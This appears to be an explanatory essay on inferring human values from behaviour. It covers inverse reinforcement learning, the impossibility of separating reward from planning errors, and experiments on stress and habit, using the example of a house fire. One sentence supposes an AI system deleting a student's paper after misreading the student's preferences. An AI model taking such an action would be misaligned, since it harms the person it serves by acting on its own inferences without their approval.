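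The learner begins by trying every environment in turn, because it does not yet know enough to choose well. Once its estimate is reliable, it picks the environment from which it would learn the most about the parts of the reward it is still unsure of. Villin and colleagues prove that after $n$ rounds, the loss from using the learned reward in any of the available environments is roughly proportional to $1/n$. This rate does not depend on the number of environments, although the guaranteed length of the opening phase does. In an environment outside this set, the loss falls at the same rate, but only down to a minimum that further demonstrations cannot reduce.

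In experiments by Villin and colleagues, the method learned equally transferable rewards from as little as a fifth of the demonstrations that other methods needed. The theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the learner knows how random the expert's choices are, and that the expert is available for repeated rounds. These assumptions suit the uses the researchers have in mind, such as a robotics laboratory that can easily change an object's weight or friction, or a driving simulator that can change road conditions.

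### Why emergencies make poor experiments

A house fire fits almost none of this description. The opening phase alone would require the resident to escape from every available burning house in turn, and most people will never be in a second fire. Amin and Singh also analyse observers who see only trajectories, but Rolland and colleagues' condition requires the observer to know the whole policy in both environments.

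Fires do differ from one another, as the theory requires, but the observer has to know how. Suppose the resident saves the laptop from one fire and the album from another ten years later. The stairs may have been safer the second time, but the observer would need to know how much safer, and investigators can rarely reconstruct such odds precisely. The resident may also have backed up the laptop in the meantime, or regretted the loss of an earlier album, in which case the two choices would reflect different reward functions.

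An observer can make up for the shortage of fires by combining the records of many residents, but only by assuming that all the residents share one reward function. That assumption might be reasonable for the desire to survive, but it is much less reasonable for how much people value photo albums, and the observer often wants to discover how people's values differ.

An experimenter could obtain the missing variation by staging emergencies and adjusting the odds of survival until the residents were indifferent, but setting fire to occupied houses would be unethical. A drill is safe because nothing will burn, but this also removes the resident's main reason for choosing one object over the other. Deceiving residents into thinking the drill was real would restore that reason, but it would also terrify them and risk injuring them.

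Ordinary life is a more practical source of additional environments. The observer could see whether the resident scans the photographs, buys a fireproof box or carries the album by hand when moving house. The resident makes many such choices, with different trade-offs from those in a fire, and the observer could use them to separate the laptop reading from the study reading quite easily. But these choices are evidence about the choice in the fire only if the resident wants the same things in both settings.

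## Telling values apart from errors of planning

A person may want the same things in every setting but pursue them well in one and badly in another. A resident who carries a photo album by hand when moving house but leaves it behind in a fire may still value it, but have forgotten it or misjudged whether the stairs were safe. An observer who doesn't assume perfect planning has to infer both what the resident wants and how well the resident pursues it from the same behaviour.

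*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most people would say the student underestimated the work. But an observer who allows only for random mistakes can't tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

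### A person as a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is the reward function and $p$ is the *planner*, a function that takes any reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's good sense, habits and mistakes. A perfect planner returns the best policy for each reward function, while a forgetful person's planner might return a policy that ignores anything out of sight.

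A pair is *compatible* with a policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. Suppose the resident saves the laptop and leaves the album upstairs. One compatible pair combines a preference for the laptop with a perfect planner. Another combines a preference for the album with the forgetful planner, since the album was out of sight.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the environment and the person's entire policy, and so can predict everything the person will do. The observer only has to find the right pair of planner and reward function, where a planner turns a reward function into a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this is impossible without further assumptions, because for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ such that $p(R) = \pi$.

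To prove this, let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. It returns $\pi$ for $R$, so the pair $(p, R)$ is compatible. The resident's behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward function, including one that rewards the resident for losing everything they own.

Moving the resident to other houses does not solve the problem. Amin and Singh's experimenter could rule out reward functions by changing the environment because they assumed that the agent would respond optimally to each change. Without that assumption, every reward function can still be paired with a planner that produces whatever the resident does in each new house. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that no description of what is can establish what ought to be without an extra premise.

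### How much an assistant could lose

Suppose a household robot has to act for the resident without knowing the resident's reward function. The *regret* of its policy is the value lost by not following the best policy for the true reward function:

$$\text{Reg}(\pi, R) = V_R^{*} - V_R^{\pi}.$$

Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for a related problem, in which an agent sees only a corrupted version of its reward. For every policy $\pi$ that the robot could follow,

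$$\max_{R} \text{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2} \max_{\pi', R} \text{Reg}(\pi', R).$$

Under some reward function, the robot's policy is at least half as bad as the worst mistake possible. Suppose the robot can save either the laptop or the album, and each is worth between −1 and 1 to the resident. The worst mistake is to save an object worth −1 and leave one worth 1, which has a regret of 2. If the robot saves the laptop with probability $q$, its regret is $2q$ when the album is the object worth 1 and $2(1-q)$ when the laptop is. The larger of these is always at least 1, and the robot can keep it to 1 only by tossing a fair coin.

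But this bound applies only to the worst case. A robot with good reason to assign some reward functions a higher probability than others could have a much smaller expected loss. The natural next step is to look for a reason to prefer some pairs to others.

### Three explanations that always fit

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. This rule does not rule out absurd pairs of planner and reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three such pairs from any policy, and all three are simple, even though a planner that ignores its reward function looks contrived.

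The reward function $R_\pi$ gives 1 for the action the person takes in each state and 0 for any other action. The *greedy planner* $p_g$ always picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The negative of a planner treats rewards as penalties and penalties as rewards, so that $-p(R) = p(-R)$. The following table applies the three pairs to the resident who saves the laptop and leaves the album.

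| Pair | What it implies about the resident | What a robot would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward: $(p_\pi, 0)$ | The resident wants nothing and would have acted in the same way whatever they wanted | Neither object matters |
| Greedy planner, reward for whatever the resident did: $(p_g, R_\pi)$ | The resident wanted each step for its own sake, including walking away from the album | The resident made no mistakes |
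| Both reversed: $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$ | The resident hated every step and chose it for that reason | Any other action would have been better |

When the resident reaches for the laptop, the greedy pair assigns that action a reward of 1 and every other action 0, and its planner picks the action with the highest reward. The reversed pair assigns reaching for the laptop a reward of −1, and its planner picks the action with the lowest reward, so both pairs predict the same movement. The greedy pair's reward also resembles the classification method's starting reward, $\log \pi(a \mid s)$.

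### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, written $K$, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. Their argument that the absurd pairs are simple has two steps.

Anyone who has a program for a compatible pair can obtain the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, which takes only a short extra instruction. The policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than any compatible pair:

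$$K(\pi) \le K(p, R) + c_1.$$

In the other direction, a program for the policy needs only a few extra lines to produce an absurd pair. For the indifferent pair, those lines are "return this policy whatever the reward" and "the reward is zero". Hence

$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(\pi) + c_2 \le K(p, R) + c_1 + c_2.$$

The indifferent pair is thus at most a fixed amount more complex than the simplest compatible pair, however complicated the person is. The same reasoning applies to the other two pairs.

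A sensible pair is just as simple to reverse. If "the resident loves the album and plans fairly well" fits the behaviour, so does "the resident hates the album and plans in exactly the opposite way". A programmer can turn one into the other by adding two minus signs.

A common simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit in its program. If, to use an invented figure, a sensible account of the resident's wants and weaknesses needs 300 more bits than the greedy pair, the prior makes it $2^{300}$ (about $2 \times 10^{90}$) times less probable. More observations cannot change this ratio, because both explanations predict the resident's behaviour perfectly.

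The case for reversal is a little weaker. If the reversed version of a sensible pair needs 20 more bits than the original, the same prior correctly makes the original about a million times more probable. But the original could equally be the longer one. "Pick the largest" and "pick the smallest" are about the same length, so which version is shorter may depend on details of the programming language that have nothing to do with the resident.

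### Are sensible explanations really longer?

The 300 bits in this example stand for the claim that an account of a person which most people would find reasonable is much more complex than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann give several arguments for this claim but don't prove it.

Human mistakes are intricate, but this alone does not show that a sensible pair of planner and reward function needs more information than the person's policy. In an experiment on *anchoring*, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to specify the size of every such effect, but the policy already includes them.

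Armstrong and Mindermann's better argument is that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. They cite work in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They also cite an experiment on a famous puzzle about gambles, in which people disagreed about the rational choice and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of survey questions can change how people describe their own values. If judgements of error vary in this way, an account of the resident's mistakes also contains information about the culture and history of the person judging, which an observer cannot get from the resident's policy.

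They add that philosophers and scientists have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple method for separating what people want from the errors they make in pursuing it. They treat this as only suggestive, since a simple method might exist that nobody has found.

The different parts of the argument therefore have quite different standing:

| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
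| Every reward function fits every policy under some planner | Proved |
| Some reward function gives at least half the worst possible regret | Proved by Everitt and colleagues for corrupted rewards; Armstrong and Mindermann apply it here |
| The three absurd pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest compatible pair | Proved for "reasonable" programming languages |
| Reversing the planner and the reward changes complexity very little | Proved for "reasonable" programming languages |
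| Sensible pairs are more complex than the absurd ones | Conjecture with informal arguments |

The condition about programming languages is necessary because the length of a program depends on the language. A language could give the sensible pair the code "0" and every other pair an enormously long code. Translating between two languages changes program lengths by at most a constant, but there is no limit to how large that constant can be for different pairs of languages. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if it can express operations like reversing a sign, or turning a policy into $R_\pi$, in a few bits. What counts as a few is a matter of judgement, and computer scientists have no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

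Most ordinary programming languages would probably qualify. A language that also had short names for common human desires and weaknesses might qualify too, and in that language the sensible pair could be the simplest. The conjecture would then be false, although both conditional results would still hold. But an analyst who chose this language would be building a theory of human nature into it before observing anyone.

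Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. A penalty for slow programs does not exclude the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as the policy. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, and limiting only the complexity of the planner favours the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex does not solve the problem either, because the requirement could be met by using the indifferent pair for everything the resident does upstairs and the greedy pair for everything on the ground floor.

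### People agree about many mistakes

People constantly infer what others want, and they often agree in their inferences. If a resident runs into a glass door on the way out, nobody thinks they wanted to hit the glass. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) builds a research programme on this observation, arguing that since most people can learn the intentions of others, a machine with enough data should be able to do so too.

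Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people draw the same conclusions from behaviour, but their theorem applies to human observers as well. People who agree must therefore already share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*.

The two positions are compatible. Leike and colleagues propose learning from a user's feedback on what a machine does, which can include scores, comparisons and demonstrations. This feedback can convey the user's own view of what went well or badly, which a recording of the user's behaviour cannot.

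If we make the widely shared assumptions that the resident in a house fire would rather live than die and is trying to get out, we can reject the indifferent pair and the reversed pair. But these assumptions do not distinguish the resident who prefers the laptop from the forgetful one who prefers the album. Observers who agree about the glass door might well disagree about the album, especially since few of them have had to leave a burning house.

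We might also be able to look inside the person instead of relying on behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She might want his money and have judged from the cards that she would probably win. Or she might want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he had an even better hand. The rewards in the two cases are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, we could tell the two motives apart by checking whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. For a human Alice, we would first have to know which brain activity represents the cards and which represents Bob.

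### Modelling particular mistakes

A more practical approach is to list the mistakes people are known to make and infer which of them a person is making. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward $d$ steps away counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its value. A larger $k$ means a more impatient person.

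Hyperbolic discounting can make people reverse their choices as time passes. With $k = 1$ and time in days, a person prefers \$100 today to \$110 tomorrow (valued at only \$55), but prefers \$110 in 31 days (valued at \$3.44) to \$100 in 30 days (valued at \$3.23). A *naive* planner does not foresee this change of mind, while a *sophisticated* one does and may take a detour to avoid temptation.

In a fire, this could reverse the conclusion that an observer draws from the resident's final choice. Suppose the resident has time to save one object and first picks up the key to the cabinet that holds the album. At that point the laptop is two minutes away and the album five. Two minutes later the resident passes the laptop, takes it and leaves. With $k = 1$ and time in minutes, a naive planner heads for the album only if

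$$\frac{v_{\text{album}}}{6} > \frac{v_{\text{laptop}}}{3},$$

and gives it up for the laptop, with the album still three minutes away, only if

$$\frac{v_{\text{album}}}{4} < v_{\text{laptop}}.$$

The album must therefore be worth between two and four laptops, although the resident saved the laptop.

Evans and colleagues' method assigns probabilities to combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience, type of planner and randomness, and updates them together using Bayes' theorem, rather than assuming in advance which mistake occurred. In one of their examples, a simulated person chooses a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers a preference for doughnuts. Their model gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, because on the second occasion the person took a route to the café that looks like a detour to avoid temptation.

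They also compared the method with human judgement. When 120 people who knew that the person on the map had accurate information rated explanations for similar routes, they gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the person gave in to temptation or avoided it. Other participants, who did not know how well informed the person was, wrote their own explanations and mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The three types of explanation that the method found most probable were also the three that participants gave most often.

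The experiment on preferences was less conclusive. Of 50 people who saw the three choices, 54 per cent thought the person preferred the café. Evans and colleagues report a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so the result is compatible with an even split. It suggests that many people consider more than which option someone chose most often, but it is weak evidence that they share the assumptions needed to infer what the person wanted.

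The method depends on the list including the mistake the person actually makes. In an example from Shah and colleagues, an observer who wrongly explained the graduate student's late nights by hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. An AI system that believed this might delete the paper so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

The observer would have to consider at least one other explanation for why the resident with the key gave up on the album, which is that the smoke was thicker than the resident had expected and giving up was sensible. It is also a guess that hyperbolic discounting applies over minutes, since the dollar example spans a month. A list of mistakes drawn up from lunch choices may leave out those that people make mainly under extreme stress.

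### When mistakes reveal more

If the observer knows which mistake a person makes, the mistake can make the person's values easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational agent stays away whatever the rewards are worth, so the observer cannot tell which it prefers. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

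Suppose the album and a box of letters are in different rooms upstairs, and a resident who goes up for either has a 20 per cent chance of getting out. Being trapped is worth −20 and leaving at once is worth 0. If neither object is worth more than 10, a rational resident leaves without them. An optimist who believes the chance is 90 per cent goes up if either object is worth more than about 2.2, and chooses the more valuable one. If the optimist goes for the letters, an observer who knows about the optimism can infer that this resident values the letters more than the album.

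An observer who assumed that the resident had judged the danger correctly would draw the much stranger conclusion that the letters were worth at least 80, because going up would then make sense only if $0.2v \ge 0.8 \times 20$. Allowing for optimism therefore helps only when the observer can measure it independently, for example by asking the resident afterwards what they thought their chances were.

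### Learning the planner from data

Nobody has a complete list of human mistakes, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner. Their neural network takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. They trained it to imitate a demonstrator, then adjusted the reward function until the network's policy matched what the demonstrator did.

Every reward function is consistent with the observed behaviour under some planner, so inferring both the reward function and the planner requires further assumptions. "On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" presents two methods, which both assume that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. One method also assumes that the true reward function is known for some tasks, and learns the planner from those. The other assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal, so it first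 trains the neural network that models the demonstrator's planning to imitate a perfect planner.

The experiments tested the methods on simulated demonstrators in 14-by-14 mazes with rewards on seven squares. Some demonstrators planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to hyperbolic discounting, and each also had a noisy version. The score was the share of the maximum true reward that a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred reward function.

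Averaged over all 12 demonstrators, the method with some known rewards scored 89.5 per cent, and the method that started from a perfect planner scored 85 or 86 per cent, depending on how the researchers trained it. The same network scored 79.7 per cent when the researchers assumed the demonstrators were Boltzmann-rational and 67 per cent when they assumed the demonstrators were optimal.

But the network also planned less accurately than an exact algorithm. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planning algorithm scored 98.1 per cent, compared with about 87 per cent for either learned planner. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from using a network was much larger than the benefit of learning the mistakes. Their full results are more mixed. The exact algorithm did well with all the noise-free demonstrators, even the biased ones, but scored below 9 per cent with two of the noisy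 ones, which lowered its average to 72 per cent. The networks date from 2019, and better ones might lose less.

The most telling result came from removing the assumption that the demonstrator was close to optimal and training the planner and the reward function together from scratch. One version of this method predicted the optimal demonstrator's actions in new mazes with 72.4 per cent accuracy, better than any other method. Yet its inferred reward function scored only 2.6 per cent, and the score was the same for every demonstrator. The method had learned to predict behaviour well while learning almost nothing about what the demonstrators wanted, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect.

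It would be risky to assume that someone fleeing a fire plans almost optimally. Learning how people plan from cases where their rewards are known is more promising. An analyst could assume that people with nothing to fetch want only to get out alive, learn from their movements how people plan in fires, and then use that model of planning to interpret the resident's choice between the laptop and the album. But people may plan an escape differently from a search for a photo album, and Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases in different tasks. Their method also learned from 7,000 complete policies with known rewards, and fire investigators have no comparable data.

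### A limit on how badly people plan

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume only that each demonstrator's behaviour falls short of the best possible by at most a stated amount $\varepsilon$, and keep every reward function for which this is true. They therefore don't need to specify what kind of mistakes people make.

To give $\varepsilon$ a fixed meaning, they require rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1. Suppose the laptop and the album are equally easy to save and together worth 1. If the resident saves the laptop and loses at most $\varepsilon$ by doing so, then

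$$v_{\text{album}} - v_{\text{laptop}} \le \varepsilon, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v_{\text{album}} \le \frac{1+\varepsilon}{2}.$$

A perfect planner ($\varepsilon = 0$) must value the album at no more than 0.5. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ the limit is 0.6, and with $\varepsilon = 1$ we can infer nothing about the album's value from the choice.

With a single demonstrator, a tight enough limit excludes the reversed pair, under which the person does as badly as possible. The other two absurd pairs satisfy the limit for any $\varepsilon$, because the person loses nothing under a constant reward or under $R_\pi$.

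More demonstrators can help because a reward function has to pass the test for all of them, so each new person can only narrow the set. A reward for doing exactly what one resident did may fail for a neighbour who acted differently. Kim and colleagues prove that observing several demonstrators can reveal the best behaviour even if none of them is close to optimal, provided that their experiences cover enough of the environment. They tested this on a grid with 20 shortcuts, where each simulated demonstrator knew about only one. As the number of demonstrators rose from one to 20, the loss that the inferred reward function assigned to the truly best policy fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum entropy IRL, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

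A constant reward still fits the observed behaviour, however many demonstrators there are. Kim and colleagues avoid it by selecting the reward function that makes the demonstrators look most successful compared with a baseline, such as random behaviour. Their method relies on another normative assumption, though a mild one, that people in fires generally do better than people moving at random.

The limit is much harder to justify. The guarantees hold only if it does not exclude the true reward function, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the right limit may be unknown in practice. In a fire, the right limit also depends on the values the observer is trying to infer. Someone who dies going back for a wallet may have lost almost everything they cared about, or may have cared about the wallet more than anyone realised. To be safe, an observer would have to set a limit so loose that it excluded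 very little. Like any method that combines the records of many residents, this one assumes that they share a reward function.

### People who are still learning

Some people choose badly at first because they do not yet know what works or what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* uses the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before discovering that they enjoy thrillers. An observer who treated every early choice as equally good evidence would misread that person's taste.

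Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider two kinds of learner. A *no-regret* learner makes mistakes, but its average loss per step from them shrinks towards zero. An observer can work out the best action from such a learner, as from a perfect planner, but cannot in general work out how the other actions compare.

The second kind of learner has an estimate of each option's reward, chooses Boltzmann-rationally according to that estimate, and gradually corrects it. The learner's occasional worse choices show how close the options are, as they do for any Boltzmann-rational person. If the observer knows the inverse temperature $\beta$, the difference between two rewards is approximately

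$$R(a) - R(b) \approx \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{N(a)}{N(b)},$$

where $N$ counts how often the learner has chosen each option.

Suppose the album is worth 1 more than the laptop, $\beta = 1$, and a resident chooses at random in the first 20 emergencies, then learns what each object is worth to them. After those 20, the resident should have chosen each object about equally often, so the observer would estimate a difference of about zero. The expected counts of each choice give an estimate of 0.78 after 100 emergencies and 0.98 after 1,000. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error shrinks in this way under fairly general conditions, but more slowly when the learner rarely chooses some of the options.

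The key assumption is that the person's estimates approach the truth over many similar choices. This could be reasonable for a firefighter who attends hundreds of call-outs and finds out how each one ended, but not for a resident in their first fire, who has had no earlier ones to learn from. A resident who leaves the album behind may discover how much it mattered only after losing it, and the observer would need a second fire with another album at risk to see the resident act on what they had learned.

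## What stress does to choice and to the inference

A resident in their first fire is probably frightened as well as inexperienced. An observer could learn how the resident plans from calm, everyday choices, and use that to interpret what the resident saved from the fire. But this works only if the resident plans the same way when frightened.

Psychologists have tested this assumption in the laboratory. They distinguish *goal-directed* behaviour, in which people choose an action for what it will bring them, from *habit*, in which a situation triggers an action because it worked in the past. A person acting towards a goal changes their policy as soon as their reward function changes, while a person acting from habit carries on as before. If stress makes people more habitual, a resident who grabs the laptop may be doing so only because they take it to work every morning.

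### Working for food that nobody wants

The usual test for habit is *outcome devaluation*. Experimenters teach people that different actions produce different foods, let them eat one of those foods until they are full, and then see whether they still choose the action that produces it. The experimenters know what people want independently of what they do, as observers of a fire rarely can, because they have just changed it. They still need a normative assumption, but only the mild one that people who have eaten as many oranges as they can will want less orange juice.

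Schwabe and Wolf (2009), in *Stress Prompts Habit Behavior in Humans*, used this test on 80 healthy students in Bochum, Germany. Those in the stress group held one hand in ice water for up to three minutes while a stranger watched and filmed them. The others held a hand in warm water with nobody watching. Twenty minutes later, when the stress hormone cortisol is close to its peak, they all sat at a computer with drinking tubes between their lips and chose repeatedly between pairs of symbols. The better symbol delivered a millilitre of chocolate milk half the time in one pair and orange juice half the time in another.

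After 225 choices, each participant ate either oranges or chocolate pudding until they wanted no more. They then chose between the same symbols again, but the computer no longer delivered milk or juice. Participants who had eaten oranges therefore couldn't taste the juice and discover that it had lost its appeal. They had to remember which symbol had led to juice and realise that they no longer wanted it.

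The researchers excluded 13 people who disliked one of the foods and seven who had not learned the task. Among the remaining 60, the unstressed participants chose the symbol for the unwanted food much less often than before, and at first seemed to avoid it. The stressed participants kept choosing it about as often as they had during training. An observer who assumed that the stressed participants were acting on their current wants would have concluded that they still wanted orange juice.

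But habit is not the only possible explanation. When Schwabe and Wolf asked which symbol had led to which drink, 58 per cent of the unstressed participants answered correctly for all the pairs, compared with 28 per cent of the stressed ones. Someone who does not know which symbol delivers orange juice cannot deliberately avoid it, however goal-directed they are. They treat the stressed participants' poorer knowledge as a further sign of habit, since people can form habits without being aware of what they have learned, but we would also expect it if stress had simply made the task harder to learn.

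In *Socially evaluated cold pressor stress after instrumental learning favors habits*, Schwabe and Wolf (2010) dealt with this problem by waiting until after the learning and the meal to apply the ice water, so that stress could affect only how people used what they had already learned. The result was the same in the 51 participants whose data they analysed. Those who had held a hand in warm water chose the symbol for the unwanted food less often than before, but those who had held a hand in ice water did not.

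### Attempts to repeat the result

In *Does stress consistently favor habits over goal-directed behaviors?* (2023), Smeets, Ashton and colleagues repeated both experiments in the Netherlands. They registered their plans in advance, consulted Schwabe about the details, and analysed data from 80 people in the first study and 95 in the second. Neither study found that stress made people rely more on habit.

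However, the unstressed participants also ignored the change in the food's value. Smeets and colleagues acknowledge that, without goal-directed behaviour in this group, they could not test whether stress reduces it. The failure is therefore good evidence that the test is unreliable, but it counts only weakly against an effect of stress.

One reason may be that people ate too much. In the first replication, average hunger fell from 57 to 8 on a 100-point scale, compared with 64 to 35 in the original experiment, and participants then liked the two drinks about equally. Overeating cannot be the whole explanation, because in the second replication participants did like the drink that matched their meal less than the other one, and even the unstressed participants still didn't choose accordingly.

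Zwosta, Karcz and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control*, did not use food. Their 129 participants first learned which of two keys would turn the screen blue or orange when a particular picture appeared. Half of them then went through a stressful procedure, either a mock job interview with mental arithmetic or arithmetic with a foot in ice water. Next, everyone practised pressing one key for each of eight pictures, 98 times per picture, to win money or avoid losing it. Finally, the money stopped and the participants had to produce particular colours again, which sometimes required the key they had practised and sometimes the other one.

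The practice did create habits, since people were slower and made more mistakes when the colour required the other key. But the effect was about the same size in both groups, and statistical tests favoured no difference between the groups over some difference by about five to one. The result was the same when the researchers compared only stressed people whose cortisol had clearly risen with unstressed people whose cortisol had not.

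This is better evidence than the failed replications because the experiment did detect habits, though weak ones. When participants could press whichever key they liked, those who had practised a right-hand response pressed the right key 70 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for those who had practised a left-hand response. A person who has picked up the same laptop every working day for years may have a much stronger habit for stress to bring out.

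*Stress diminishes outcome but enhances response representations during instrumental learning* (Meier, Staresina and colleagues, 2022) provides more recent evidence on the other side. In the study, 58 people played a game of trading cards with aliens, and one kind of card temporarily became worthless at three points. By the third time, people who had been stressed by a mock job interview chose the worthless card more often than the others did. Both groups made the right choice 99 per cent of the time when no card was worthless, so ignorance is a less likely explanation than in the first experiment. The stressed group's brain activity also showed weaker traces of the expected outcome and stronger traces of the response.

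These experiments make it doubtful that moderate stress reliably makes people act out of habit. It may do so in some people or after long practice. Smeets and colleagues list earlier studies that found the effect only in people with poor working memory, a strong cortisol response or chronic stress, but Zwosta and colleagues looked for the last two patterns and found neither. An observer of a fire should therefore treat habit as one possible explanation of the resident's choice, without assuming that alarm caused it.

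### Changes in learning and in attitudes to risk

Habit is only one way a planner could change. Park, Lee and Chey (2017), in *Stress enhances model-free reinforcement learning only after negative outcome*, studied how stress affects what people learn from bad luck. Each of their 52 participants made a first choice that usually led to a particular second stage, where another choice won either 100 points or nothing. The chances of winning changed every 40 rounds without warning.

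Someone who understands this game will discount a loss that followed an unusual path, because repeating the first choice would probably lead somewhere else. Someone who repeats what worked and drops what didn't will ignore the path. After holding a hand in ice water, participants moved towards the second strategy, but only after a round in which they had won nothing. They also took longer to adjust when the chances changed and won fewer points.

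This behaviour does not seem to be habit in the earlier sense. The stressed students in Bochum persisted with an action that no longer brought anything they wanted, while the stressed players in this game were more likely than other players to abandon a choice after a single failure. A resident who went for the laptop out of routine would resemble the students, and one who tried the stairs once, met smoke and gave up on the album could resemble the players.

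Stress might also change how people feel about risk. Yamakawa, Ohira and colleagues (2016), in *Prolonged Effects of Acute Stress on Decision-Making under Risk*, offered male students in Nagoya choices between a guaranteed amount of money and a gamble, two hours after either a stressful mock interview or quiet reading. The stressed students gambled less than the others when they stood to gain money and the two options had the same average payoff. Stress made no difference to their choices about losses. The study included only 14 stressed and 12 unstressed men, so this limited result is quite uncertain.

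Yamakawa and colleagues cite earlier studies in which stress made people more willing to take risks, others in which it made them less willing, and some in which it made no difference. In one experiment, people became more cautious 5 or 18 minutes after the stress but more daring after 28 minutes. If that pattern is real, the same resident might refuse to climb the stairs early in a fire and attempt them later, even though what they want hasn't changed.

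An observer can easily mistake a new attitude to risk for a new set of values. Suppose the album is worth 2 to the resident and the laptop 1. An attempt to save the album succeeds 80 per cent of the time and otherwise yields nothing, while the laptop is certain to be saved. The attempt is worth 1.6 on average, against 1 for the laptop, but a resident whom stress has made cautious may still take the laptop. Most IRL methods assume that people care only about averages, so an observer using one would infer that the album was worth less than $1/0.8 = 1.25$.

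### From ice water to a burning house

In the laboratory, experimenters can put people under stress without changing the choice in front of them. The ice water is gone by the time participants choose between symbols, and it has nothing to do with orange juice. If the stressed group then chooses differently, we can attribute the difference to the stress. A fire frightens the resident but also changes the odds, the options and the time available, so an observer can't tell which of these changed the choice.

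But laboratory stress is much milder than mortal danger. Schwabe and Wolf's first stress group rated the stressfulness of the ice water at 37 out of 100, and anyone who found it too unpleasant could take their hand out. Only a millilitre of juice depended on each choice. A resident with a child upstairs has far more reason to concentrate, and the extra effort might offset some effects of fear. However, extreme fear might also disrupt planning in ways that ice water could not.

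The experiments also differ from emergencies in their timing. In most of them, people made the important choices at least 20 minutes after the stress began, so that cortisol would be high. Adrenaline rises and fades sooner. In Yamakawa and colleagues' experiment, adrenaline was higher in the stressed group straight after the interview, but half an hour later the two groups no longer differed. Someone choosing what to take from a burning house may have only a few minutes, when adrenaline has already risen but cortisol may not have. Findings about people with high cortisol and normal adrenaline may apply poorly to that choice.

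The people in these studies were also mostly healthy young students, and Smeets and colleagues could accept only about a fifth to a quarter of those they screened. The experiments still make it reasonable to suspect that stress can change how people choose without changing what they want. But an observer cannot work out from them how large the change would be in a fire, or even in which direction.

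### A bag in the overhead locker

The resident's problem also arises, in a more public setting, when people evacuate a burning aircraft. A passenger might hear the crew shout to leave everything behind, but still take a bag from the overhead locker before heading for the exit.

An observer might conclude that the passenger values the bag more than a few seconds of safety. The bag could contain a passport, medicine or the only copy of a thesis. But the passenger has taken a bag from the locker at the end of every previous flight, so seeing people stand in the aisle may have triggered the habit. Alternatively, the passenger may have seen no flames and thought there was plenty of time.

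A passenger might also take a bag without misjudging their own safety. If the aisle is already full, a passenger in a window seat cannot move anyway, and may lose no time by reaching for the bag. The people behind then have to wait while the passenger drags it towards the slide. The choice might therefore reveal more about how much the passenger cares about strangers, or has thought about them, than about how much they value the bag.

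These explanations make different predictions. If passengers take bags out of attachment, they should leave behind those that contain only dirty laundry, whereas habit would lead them to take those too. If they misjudge the risk, passengers who can see the fire should take fewer bags than those on the other side of the cabin. If they take bags because the aisle is blocked, people beside a clear exit should leave theirs. To test these predictions, an observer would need to know what was in the bags, where people sat and what they could see. A video of people sliding down with suitcases shows almost none of this.

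It can be unclear why a person runs into a burning house to save a stranger. Rescuers may say afterwards that they acted without thinking. That account is not enough to conclude either that the rescue was a reflex or that it revealed the rescuer's deepest values, free of calculation.

Neither conclusion follows, because a fast decision is not necessarily a habit in the sense the experiments measure, and few people have had the chance to practise rescuing strangers. The better test is whether the rescuer would have stopped if a neighbour had shouted that the house was empty. A rescuer who would have stopped at once was pursuing a goal, even if they had barely thought about it, while one who would have run in anyway was behaving more like the students who kept working for orange juice.

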